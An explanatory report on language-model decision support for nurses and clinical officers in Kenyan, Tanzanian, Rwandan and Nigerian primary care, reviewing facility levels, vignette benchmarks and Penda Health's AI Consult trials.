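# Language models in low-resource primary care: safety and deployment in dispensaries and health centres

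## Who works in a dispensary or health centre, and what would a language model do there?

Primary care is the first care people reach when they fall ill. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, nurses and other health workers with two to four years of training provide a large part of it, often with no doctor to ask. Health organisations have begun to offer these workers advice from language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce written answers to written or spoken input. This is a form of decision support, in which software advises a health worker about a particular patient and the worker makes the decision. One example is AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's model GPT-4o and runs inside the electronic patient record at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki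 and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult with 103 clinicians.

How useful a piece of advice is depends on where it is given. If the advice is to X-ray a child's chest, hospital staff can order the X-ray on site, but a child at a village clinic would have to travel for it.

### From the community post to the district hospital

Kenya sorts its health facilities into six levels. Counties manage the first five and the national government manages the sixth, and patients may move from one level to the next with a referral letter (The Star, a Kenyan newspaper, 2023). The *Technical Classification of Levels of Health-Care Delivery*, a schedule to the country's Health Act, describes the levels in law. Level 1 is the community, where community health workers (CHWs), who are lay or briefly trained, visit households, encourage healthy habits and watch for signs that someone needs a clinic.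 Draft rules from KMPDC, the council that licenses Kenya's doctors and health facilities, limit a community unit to 5,000 people. A community health extension worker is in charge of each unit. In Nigeria, community health extension workers (CHEWs) have a different job. They hold a three-year diploma and trained for outreach and basic care, but are often the main provider in a rural clinic.

Level 2 is the dispensary, which in East Africa means a small public clinic, not a pharmacy counter. It treats minor ailments, has no inpatients, and is run by a nurse or a clinical officer (a non-physician clinician who diagnoses and prescribes). The Kenya Gazette's *Categorization of Facilities* (2020) also lists immunisation, emergency maternity care and "limited laboratory services" among its services. Level 3, the health centre, delivers babies and can keep patients under observation. Level 4 is the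 primary hospital, roughly what other countries call a district hospital, with wards, surgery, radiology and specialised laboratory tests. Its duties under the schedule include clinical supervision of lower-level facilities, so on paper the dispensary nurse has someone senior to consult.

Tanzania has pursued a similar pattern. A government programme from 2007 to 2017 aimed for a dispensary in every village, a health centre in every ward and a hospital in every district. In its *Basic Standards for Health Facilities*, the Ministry of Health (2017) reported 5,839 dispensaries, 709 health centres and 256 hospitals on the mainland in 2014, so about six in every seven facilities were dispensaries.

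| Facility | In charge | Minimum staff | Beds | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispensary, Kenya | Nurse or clinical officer | Two nurses and three technicians (laboratory, nutrition, public health), in KMPDC's draft | No inpatients | Limited laboratory |
| Dispensary, Tanzania | Clinical officer | Eight: two clinical officers or clinical assistants, two nurses, a pharmaceutical assistant, a laboratory assistant, two attendants | Four, for observation up to 24 hours | Basic laboratory; ultrasound optional |
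| Basic health centre, Kenya | Clinical officer or medical officer | Varies | 8 to 16, in KMPDC's draft | Routine tests, malaria, HIV, tuberculosis smear |
| Health centre, Tanzania | Medical officer or assistant medical officer | Includes those two, four clinical officers and 27 nursing staff | 24 to 60 | Laboratory and ultrasound; X-ray optional |

These are minimums on paper, and staffing falls below them when someone is on leave. KMPDC's draft list for a Kenyan dispensary includes no doctor or clinical officer. In Tanzania, a dispensary's outside supervisor may also be a clinical officer and may cover up to five facilities. The supervisor must be present for at least two hours twice a week, so patients who come at other times may be seen without one.

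### What each cadre may do

Clinical officers have the clearest legal powers. In Kenya they complete a three-year diploma. Under the *Clinical Officers (Training, Registration and Licensing) Act*, a licensed clinical officer may examine patients, diagnose, order laboratory and imaging tests, prescribe treatment and perform procedures within the scope of that training. The Act also requires clinical officers to work for three years under a senior clinical officer or senior medical officer before opening a private practice. This condition does not apply to government employees, so a clinical officer in a public dispensary may not have three years of supervised experience.

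The law is less clear for nurses, especially on what they may diagnose and prescribe. Kenya's *Nurses and Midwives Act* (1983) divides them into registered and enrolled nurses, governs their licences, and allows those with at least three years' experience in community nursing or midwifery to run their own clinics. *Scope of Practice for Nurses and Midwives in Kenya* (2025) describes duties that vary from county to county and facilities that shift diagnosis and prescribing onto nurses without protocols. Mukuna, Okile and Marusoi, who wrote it as officers of the profession's regulator, the Nursing Council of Kenya, want a national document that lists procedures, decision authority and limits for each grade of nurse. In the meantime, a nurse who runs a dispensary still has to diagnose and prescribe, because dispensaries exist to treat minor ailments.

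Tanzanian nurses train for two years for a certificate, three for a diploma or four for a degree. The country's legislation does not authorise them to prescribe without a physician's involvement, according to *Nurse Prescribing Practices* (Duma, Iseselo and Mkoka, 2026). The nursing council's scope of practice does allow advanced nurse practitioners, who hold at least a master's degree, to do so, but the regulations don't define how far that power extends. Duma and colleagues cite a survey in four regions which found that nurses were nonetheless prescribing medicines and performing minor surgery beyond what their education had prepared them for.

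Dispensing (handing over the medicine) is formally a separate job from prescribing. A Tanzanian dispensary should have a pharmaceutical assistant or dispenser who checks that an authorised prescriber wrote the prescription and that it is complete, with the patient's weight, age, diagnosis and allergies. The facility may stock only the medicines that the ministry allows at its level. KMPDC's draft staff list for a Kenyan dispensary has no pharmacy worker, so the nurse who chose the medicine presumably also hands it over, with no second person to check the prescription.

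These differences matter for software that recommends treatment. If the software says "start an antibiotic", a Kenyan clinical officer may lawfully do so, a Kenyan nurse's authority to do so depends on local custom, and a Tanzanian nurse has no legal power to do so alone.

### Too few clinicians, and care that often falls short

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, as Agweyu and colleagues note, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Other health workers are also in short supply. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (Brey, Gitau, Miles and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 projection of a worldwide shortage of about 10 million health workers by 2030, concentrated where disease is most common. It also notes that a rural nurse might treat more than 70 patients a day. By comparison, Tanzania's staffing table assumes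 an average of 40 outpatients a day at a dispensary with two clinical officers and two nurses.

Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Brey and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that 8.6 million deaths a year in 137 of these countries are associated with inadequate access to good care. If the two figures describe the same deaths, about five million people a year die after reaching a health facility. That total covers hospitals as well as dispensaries, and it does not separate people who needed a better decision at the first visit from those who needed oxygen or an ambulance.

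*Navigating Scarcity* reports 2021 interviews with 12 health workers at three primary care facilities in Tanzania's Kilimanjaro region about treating critically ill patients. The workers described both clinical uncertainty, which advice might reduce, and scarce resources, which it would not. They proposed government investment in infrastructure, broader training and updated policies. The sample is too small and local to represent the country, but these answers are a reason not to assume that every bad outcome comes from a lack of knowledge.

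Staff still need help with clinical knowledge. In *Using human-centered design to shape locally relevant AI in health care*, Wanjiru and Newton (2025) describe how PATH, a global health organisation, asked nurses in three Kenyan counties to write down the questions that come up during their work. The resulting cases included which laboratory test to order when working alone and when to refer a patient whose symptoms overlap. A doctor on site would be able to answer these questions quickly.

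### How a model turns a note into advice

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible next token is, given all the text so far, then picks one and adds it. Training makes the likely continuation useful. The model has processed so much medical writing that, after a description of a feverish child with a stiff neck, the probable next words concern meningitis. The model does not examine the patient, and it has no guideline to work from unless the developers supply one. Some tools do this by retrieval, in which software finds the guideline passages that match a question and gives them to the model before it answers.

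When a clinic uses AI Consult, the clinical officer fills in the record as usual. The software removes the patient's identifying details and sends the rest, both the tick-box fields and the free text, to GPT-4o with a standing set of instructions. These define the model's role, steer it towards Kenya's national treatment guidelines, set out what counts as a minor or a serious problem, and include a few worked examples. The developers also turned down the setting that controls randomness in the choice of words, so that similar notes produce similar advice, and capped the reply at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. The reply has a fixed format and a colour: green for no issues, yellow for minor ones, and red for critical concerns. The clinical officer can accept the suggestions, change them or ignore them.

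A language model can work with free text, such as a nurse's note that reads "hot body 3/7, not feeding well", whereas older rule-based tools follow fixed steps written in advance from a guideline. Its advice is based only on the note, so it can't account for anything the nurse did not observe or write down. Most of the text used in training also comes from high-income health systems, so the most probable answer may suit a patient in Boston better than one in Kakamega, where the common diseases, style of notes and available supplies are different.

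### Four forms of tool, and one feverish child

Developers mainly package these models as an automatic check inside the patient record, a chat tool, a voice assistant, or an offline app on a phone. An ordinary consultation for fever shows where each would be used. We chose fever because 60% of the patients in the Penda trial had a febrile or infectious illness.

A mother brings her two-year-old son, who has had a fever for three days, to a Kenyan dispensary where a nurse is seeing patients alone. Tanzania's standards for an outpatient visit give the usual order of work: a history, then an examination with temperature, pulse, breathing rate and weight, then a diagnosis and any laboratory tests.

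The nurse is holding and watching the child while she takes the history, so this is a natural time to use a voice assistant, which turns speech into text, passes it to a model and reads the answer aloud. Without putting the boy down, she could ask which danger signs to look for at his age. The tool first has to recognise her words, in whatever language she uses and over the noise of a waiting room.

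She examines him. He weighs 11 kilograms, has a cough, and takes 44 breaths a minute. A malaria test is negative. If she is unsure what else could explain the fever, she could type the case into a chat tool on a phone or computer and ask. The breathing rate matters most, because standard guidance on childhood illness counts 40 or more breaths a minute as fast at this age, and fast breathing with a cough points to pneumonia. If she includes the rate, a competent model has enough information to suggest pneumonia. If she types only "fever three days, cough, malaria negative", it may offer a sensible list of causes but leave open whether he has pneumonia. A chat tool also depends on her noticing that she is unsure, because a nurse who is confident in a wrong diagnosis does not open it.

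The automatic check is the form that runs without her asking a question. Suppose she distrusts the test, as clinicians sometimes do, and records malaria with an antimalarial prescription. A check like AI Consult would read the note as she filled it in and should turn red, because the diagnosis contradicts the test result. But if she never counted the breaths or entered the test result, the note would contain no contradiction, and the light could stay green. The check also needs an electronic record, and Brey and colleagues point out that many primary care facilities still work on paper.

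AI Consult is part of a cloud-based record, and most chat and voice tools also send text to a distant data centre. These tools stop working when the network drops. An offline app runs the model on the phone itself, so the nurse could ask it any of the same questions during a power cut or on a home visit. However, a model that fits on a phone is far smaller than GPT-4o.

The nurse then decides whether to refer the boy or send him home. If he cannot drink or has had a convulsion, he needs a hospital, and a chat tool or voice assistant could draft the referral letter while she looks for transport. If he can go home, she works out the dose from his weight, checks that the medicine is in stock, and tells his mother which signs mean she should bring him back.

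## How well do models answer the questions that nurses and community health workers ask?

Before putting a language model in a clinic, researchers usually test it on vignettes, which are short written patient cases. In Kenya and Rwanda, local health workers wrote or recorded thousands of these cases, and models answered a sample of them better than local clinicians did on almost every measure. This is good evidence of the models' medical knowledge but weaker evidence of their safety, because the usual way of scoring answers is poor at detecting rare, dangerous ones.

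### Models against local clinicians

For the Kenyan cases, 145 nurses in three counties wrote 7,606 scenarios from their own practice. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues recruited 51 medical graduates to answer them by hand, as if advising the nurse (*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, 2026). Removing unsuitable scenarios and poor answers left 5,107 scenarios. The team drew 507 of these at random from 12 areas of nursing, including child health, emergencies and palliative care, and gave them to five models in mid-2025: GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-Flash and MedGemma from Google, and DeepSeek-R1.

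Six Kenyan family physicians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. They scored 11 domains from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), so a high score for harm means a safer answer. Two physicians scored each answer, and when their scores differed by one point, the lower score counted.

| Domain | Clinicians' mean | Models' means, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
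| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25 to 4.73 |
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| Logical structure | 2.96 | 4.30 to 4.73 |
| Understands the question | 2.99 | 4.32 to 4.74 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54 to 4.81 |
| Clear communication | 3.95 | 4.65 to 4.80 |
| No irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |
| Fits local conditions | 4.33 | Up to 4.86 |
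| No demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91 to 4.94 |

The model o3 scored highest in nearly every domain, with 4.72 for following guidelines and 4.68 for leaving out nothing critical. However, the five models were statistically indistinguishable in most domains. Even MedGemma, which can run on modest hardware, scored well above the clinicians.

Those clinicians were all doctors, and more than half had under a year's experience. Mwaniki and colleagues chose them because junior doctors often supervise nurses in Kenya's public clinics. The study therefore compares a model with the kind of doctor a nurse might phone. It does not measure how well nurses or clinical officers would answer on their own.

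Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, asked 101 community health workers in Rwanda to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical cases, using a phone app. Local nurses accepted 5,609 of the 7,143 recordings. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then answered the accepted questions as they might on a telephone advice line. Senior doctors scored a sample of 524 question-answer pairs, along with five models' answers to the same questions, and dropped 18 on which they could not agree.

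Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 out of 5 across all domains and GPT-4o averaged 4.48. On the English questions, Gemini-2 scored 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron-70B, an open medical model, 3.99. All five scored higher than the local clinicians on every metric, and Gemini-2 outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The models' scores also varied less by topic. The nurses averaged 4.08 on maternal and newborn health but 3.24 on family planning, while Gemini-2's best and worst topics were 0.31 points apart.

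The doctors scored 105 of the questions entirely in Kinyarwanda. Meditron's output in that language was unusable. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English but still did better than the clinicians. However, linguists had corrected the transcripts of the community health workers' recordings, so the test did not include the errors that speech recognition would add.

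### Why the true gap may be smaller

The models wrote much longer answers than the doctors. In Kenya, the clinicians' median answer was 100 words, compared with 377 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1,015 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A longer answer has more room for warnings and alternative diagnoses, and the largest gap between models and clinicians in the Kenyan table is for leaving out critical information.

Rutunda and colleagues give an example of the difference. A CHW asks how to help a 52-year-old woman who has become distressed during commemorations of the 1994 genocide. In one short paragraph, the clinician suggests post-traumatic stress disorder and says she needs a psychiatrist. Gemini-2's reply fills most of a page and covers a calming exercise, slow breathing, what not to ask, whether she has enough to eat, where to refer her and how the CHW should look after herself. It is more useful to someone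 sitting beside the woman, but it takes far longer to read. At ordinary reading speed, 1,015 words take about four minutes, and a nurse who sees 70 patients in an eight-hour day has about seven minutes for each.

The doctors and the models also had somewhat different tasks. Mwaniki and colleagues note that the doctors were advising a trained nurse and could assume she knew the basics, while the models were told to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. A doctor who doesn't remind a nurse to take a temperature loses points, even though the omission may not matter.

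The physicians who scored the Kenyan answers often disagreed. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Depending on the domain, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers and from -0.10 to 0.40 for the models' answers. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, so these figures probably exaggerate the disagreement about the models. Random disagreement would not produce a gap of more than a point and a half between the models' and clinicians' scores. A shared preference for long, well-organised answers could produce part of it, and the physicians could often have guessed from the style which answers came from a model.

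The Rwandan result doesn't settle this because it isn't an independent check. The two studies share several authors, used similar scoring systems, and both involved PATH.

### When health workers use the model themselves

In a clinic, a health worker reads the model's answer and decides what to tell the patient. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) tested this step in Lagos, Nigeria, with 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers. Each answered 15 questions about pregnancy, newborn babies, contraception and sexually transmitted infections, first with their usual resources and then again with ChatGPT-3.5. The questions came from women who had spoken to health coaches at mDoc, the digital health company behind the study. Four clinicians scored the 1,080 answers on a five-point scale without knowing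 which ones had involved ChatGPT.

The CHEWs gained most, with their median score rising from 3 to 4 for completeness, empathy, fit with local circumstances and overall preference. The nurses' medians rose on all of these except local fit. The doctors' medians did not change, although the statistical analysis detected small improvements. For accuracy and safety, every group's median was 4 with and without ChatGPT. The scores did shift upwards around that median, but the four raters agreed less about safety than about anything else.

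Everyone answered without help first, so some of the improvement may come from answering the same questions twice. Most participants also pasted the patient's question into ChatGPT word for word, and the CHEWs were less likely than the doctors or nurses to report disagreeing with its replies. Eight women who used mDoc's service compared pairs of answers. They trusted the ChatGPT-aided answer more in 60% of comparisons, and in 70% when a CHEW had written it. This extra trust makes any error by the model more dangerous.

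### What a high average can hide

All three studies report a mean or median score, which describes the typical answer, but a safety decision also depends on the worst answers. Suppose doctors score 100 answers from each of two models, and a score of 1 means the advice could kill someone.

| Score | Answers from model A | Answers from model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 50 | 56 |
| 4 | 50 | 42 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
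| Mean | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The models have the same mean score, and model B gives more perfect answers. But a dispensary that saw 40 patients a day and asked model B about each one would receive about four potentially fatal recommendations in a five-day week.

Averaging across domains makes the problem worse. An answer that scores 1 for severity of harm and 5 in the ten other domains averages 4.64, which is higher than Gemini-2's overall mean in Rwanda. Mwaniki and colleagues avoid this by reporting the harm domains separately, but the original problem remains.

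A sample of 507 answers can also miss rare errors. If a model makes a certain dangerous error once in 1,000 answers, there is about a 60% chance that the error never appears in the sample.

Newer models have also begun to reach the top of the scale. In *Beyond accuracy*, an October 2026 study of care after childbirth, experts gave ChatGPT 5.5 a perfect 5 for safety on all 120 of its nursing care plans. No later model can score higher, so the scale can no longer show whether one is safer. Counting specific dangerous errors over many more cases would be more informative.

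### How often models missed an emergency

*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) counted one kind of dangerous error. It tested models on 200 invented cases of fever, which a program generated to match the overall statistics of 1,200 real visits to 19 primary health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. For each case, a model had to choose whether to refer the patient within an hour, refer them the same day, or treat them at the centre. Half the cases needed referral within an hour, including cases of meningitis, severe malaria and severe pneumonia.

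None of the six models recommended treating any of those 100 emergencies at the centre. Zero errors in 100 cases is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.6%. The models were much less reliable at choosing the exact level of urgency.

| Model | Correct choices out of 200 | Emergencies marked "treat here", out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 135 (67.5%) | 0 |
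| Llama 4 Scout | 119 (59.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86 (43.0%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 (39.0%) | 0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2 (1.0%) | 0 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |

The perfect safety scores are less reassuring than they look, because a model could tell a patient with meningitis to go to hospital some time that day, when the right answer was within the hour, and lose no safety points. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of model that might run in a clinic without an internet connection, made 122 mistakes. Only 100 cases were non-emergencies, so it got at least 22 of the 100 emergencies wrong. By the same arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B got at least 14 wrong. In each of these emergencies, the model must have either understated the urgency or given no readable answer.

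Unreadable answers also counted as safe. Qwen 3 and GPT OSS almost never gave their choice in the required format, perhaps because the test cut replies off at 150 tokens, yet both scored 100% for safety. A program that printed nothing would get the same score, and so would one that referred every patient within the hour. The second program would also be right in 50% of cases, more than either of the weaker Llama models, but it would be useless in a health centre because it would send every child with simple malaria to hospital.

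The answer key also has problems. One person set the correct answers, and no independent doctor checked them. That person founded a clinical tool that runs on Claude Sonnet, the top scorer. The paper lists 40 cases as suitable for treatment at the centre, but its breakdown by disease has 47. Gabriel and colleagues also attribute Claude's lead partly to embedded World Health Organization guidelines, but all six models received the same prompt, which named the guidelines without including their text. The test is best read as a first attempt. Its useful result is that models rarely miss an emergency completely but often misjudge how urgent it is.

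### Which scores are out of date

The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. The best record of how fast they have improved on health questions is HealthBench, a test from OpenAI. It consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, and 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, according to the abstract on LLM Stats' *HealthBench Hard* page. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the same family as the model in the Lagos study, scored 16%. Charts from OpenAI put later models far ahead. OpenAI also charted errors in urgent conversations and failures to adapt to local conditions around the world:

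| Model | HealthBench score | Error rate, urgent conversations | Failure to adjust for global health context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 20.6% | 13.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

A model with a high average score can still make frequent errors in urgent cases. GPT-4o's average score in Rwanda was 4.48 out of 5, but its error rate on HealthBench's urgent conversations was about one in five. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but someone who had seen only the Rwandan score would not have expected that error rate.

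GPT-5-thinking is a 2025 model. By 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well on health questions as OpenAI's frontier models, according to the company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. On the *Healthcare & Medical Index*, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, the leaders in September 2026 were Claude Opus 5.5 with 61, Claude Fable 5.1 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 52. These scores can't be compared with GPT-5-thinking's 67.2% on HealthBench, because the index combines medical knowledge with harder office work, such as using software and reading long patient files. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a test of reasoning over long, fragmented medical records, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passes only 43.9%. That weakness matters much less to a dispensary nurse, whose notes are a few lines long, than it would to an insurance company.

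The absolute scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini-2 and DeepSeek-R1 are now out of date, and GPT-4o's error rate in urgent cases is a poor guide to any current model. IyàwóBench's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Llama models are also becoming outdated. The clinicians' scores and the questions themselves remain useful. Both the Kenyan and the Rwandan teams have published the cases they scored, so a developer can give them to a new model. Generating all 507 Kenyan answers cost $3.86 with GPT-4.1 and $8.68 with o3. Paying doctors to judge the answers costs far more, at $9.17 for each assessment in Rwanda.

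### What a written case leaves out

A better model will still have only the information the health worker enters. A nurse who has written a vignette has already done much of the work of diagnosis by taking the history, examining the patient and deciding which findings to mention.

The researchers also removed many of the cases in which facts were missing. The Rwandan nurses rejected about one recording in five, sometimes because it gave too little information for a clinician to answer. CHWs were told to record in a quiet place and to give the patient's age and sex. The Kenyan doctors discarded incomplete scenarios too. These steps make the comparison between models and clinicians fair, but a tool in daily use will receive incomplete questions. The study scores do not measure whether it would ask for the missing facts or guess.

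Both studies allowed one question and one answer, so the models could not get missing details by asking for them, as a doctor on the telephone would. Gemini-2 ended its reply about the distressed woman by asking what services the CHW had nearby, but nobody answered. Models seem to be weaker when they have to reason from partial information. A Harvard team gave 21 models 29 cases and scored several stages of reasoning, from the first list of possible causes to treatment. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reports that the first list was a weak point and that overall scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. Both models are out of date, so the weakness may have shrunk.

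Finally, no one has to act on the answer to a written case. The raters in Kenya judged whether advice suited local conditions in general, but did not check it against the medicines a particular facility had in stock or what a particular nurse may lawfully prescribe. Mwaniki and colleagues point out that some of the doctors' lower-scoring answers may have been sensible adjustments to cost, workload and supplies. One way to make the tests stricter is to base the questions on the rules for each level of care. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for doing so with Kenya's guidelines for dispensaries and health centres.

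Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that even correct, practical advice helps a patient only if the health worker follows it. The next step in Rwanda is a field study of models as advisers to working community health workers. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) is the published protocol for that study.

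## Did an AI check improve care in Kenyan clinics?

Two large studies at Penda Health compared clinicians who had AI Consult with colleagues who did not. In both, doctors who later read the records found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans when the clinician had the tool. Neither study showed that patients recovered better.

### From a button to an automatic check

In 2019 and 2020, before language models existed in their present form, Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality work at the same time. But the tool covered few conditions, and clinicians still made many errors in history-taking and diagnosis.

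In the first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button during a visit, chose what to get feedback on, and read the model's reply. Penda's quality team scored 100 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 replies a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not score the remaining one because the record contained too little information. However, clinicians used the button in only about 60% of visits, partly because pressing it interrupted the consultation.

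The second version, in January 2025, removed the button. The software now sends the record to the model whenever the clinician moves on from one of five fields: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. A green result appears as a tick, and a yellow one as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. A red result appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

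Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda later added the green tick because, without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. It set the threshold for red alerts by trial and error. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but an incomplete history often does not, because early versions kept interrupting for details that Penda's clinicians rarely record.

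OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) includes part of the record from a real visit by a patient who had been vomiting. During a visit, the clinical officer types in the complaint, then the history and examination, and the software checks each in turn. The officer then orders tests. This patient's test for streptococcus, the usual bacterial cause of a sore throat, was negative. A blood count showed anaemia, with a haemoglobin of 9.9 g/dL and unusually small red cells. The officer entered "tonsilitis, acute bacterial" as the diagnosis.

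The check usually takes under three seconds. It flagged that the diagnosis did not account for the anaemia, and recommended looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency, and adding the anaemia to the plan. The officer added iron deficiency anaemia and vomiting to the list of diagnoses. The check runs again when the officer changes an entry or enters the medicines.

The warning helped the patient by correctly pointing out anaemia that the officer had missed. But the published record shows no test to distinguish iron deficiency from thalassaemia, an inherited condition that also makes red cells small. The officer also kept the bacterial diagnosis, even though the test was negative and the symptom score the officer had added made streptococcus unlikely.

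### The 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the automatic version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at each of 15 Nairobi clinics. After some staff left, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their tables, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI reports 20,859 visits for the first group, so someone probably swapped two digits. The error is too small to affect the results.

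To count errors, 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main study period, from March onwards. Its first two columns are calculated from the reductions and yearly totals that Korom and colleagues report.

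| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | Visits with an error, with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The doctors found a treatment error in more than half of ordinary visits. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that such high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit. The same strict standard applied to both groups, so it would not create a difference by itself, but an avoided error could be a missing follow-up plan as well as a wrong medicine.

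They also judged only what clinicians had written. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. A clinician who had always told mothers when to come back, but had not written it down before, would appear to improve just by typing more. The largest reduction, in history-taking errors, is the most open to this doubt.

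Clinicians benefited little from the software until Penda coached them to use it. In February, when they had initial training but no follow-up, those with the tool made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, differences that chance could explain. In March, Penda appointed experienced users at each clinic to coach their colleagues. Managers tracked who acted on red alerts and told each clinician how they ranked against their peers. Coaches also persuaded clinicians who wrote their notes after a visit to write them during it, while they could still change the plan. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to 20%, while the equivalent figure for clinicians without the tool stayed near 40%.

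Coaching was only part of the reason for the improvement. Penda also fixed slow and unreliable alerts during February, and by March the clinicians had had a month's practice. But only clinicians with the tool received coaching, so the 16% and 13% reductions reflect the combined effect of AI Consult and a management campaign. A clinic that installs the software without coaching its staff should expect results closer to February's.

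OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the research, advised on the tool's development, selected the 108 doctors, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. Random assignment and blinded scoring limit how much these interests could have affected the results. The team has released its analysis code but not the patient data, so outsiders can't repeat the count.

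Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, and about 39% responded. Among those who responded, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool and 4.3% of patients seen without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff filed 12 patient-safety reports across the two groups, and Penda's reviewers attributed none to the tool's advice.

The tool made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. For a nurse who sees 70 patients a day, an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add about four hours to the day.

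### The 2026 trial

Four days after that study ended, a more independent trial began in the same network. PATH sponsored it and the Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) stated in advance that the main aim was to learn whether the tool reduces how many patients return with unresolved problems or need emergency care.

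Agweyu and colleagues ran a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups to each arm instead of single patients. Each group was the patients of one clinical officer. Of the 103 officers, 52 had AI Consult and 51 used the same electronic record without it. If the researchers had randomised individual patients, officers could have applied what they learned from the tool to patients in the control arm.

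The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which arm each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Treatment failure meant a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level or emergency care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the patient's arm, reviewed each possible failure, and a third decided if the two could not agree.

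Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The best estimate is therefore that AI Consult lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, including no effect.

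### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly against the tool, which has made the publicity confusing. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw percentages, which are worse with AI. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI arm had eight more failures.

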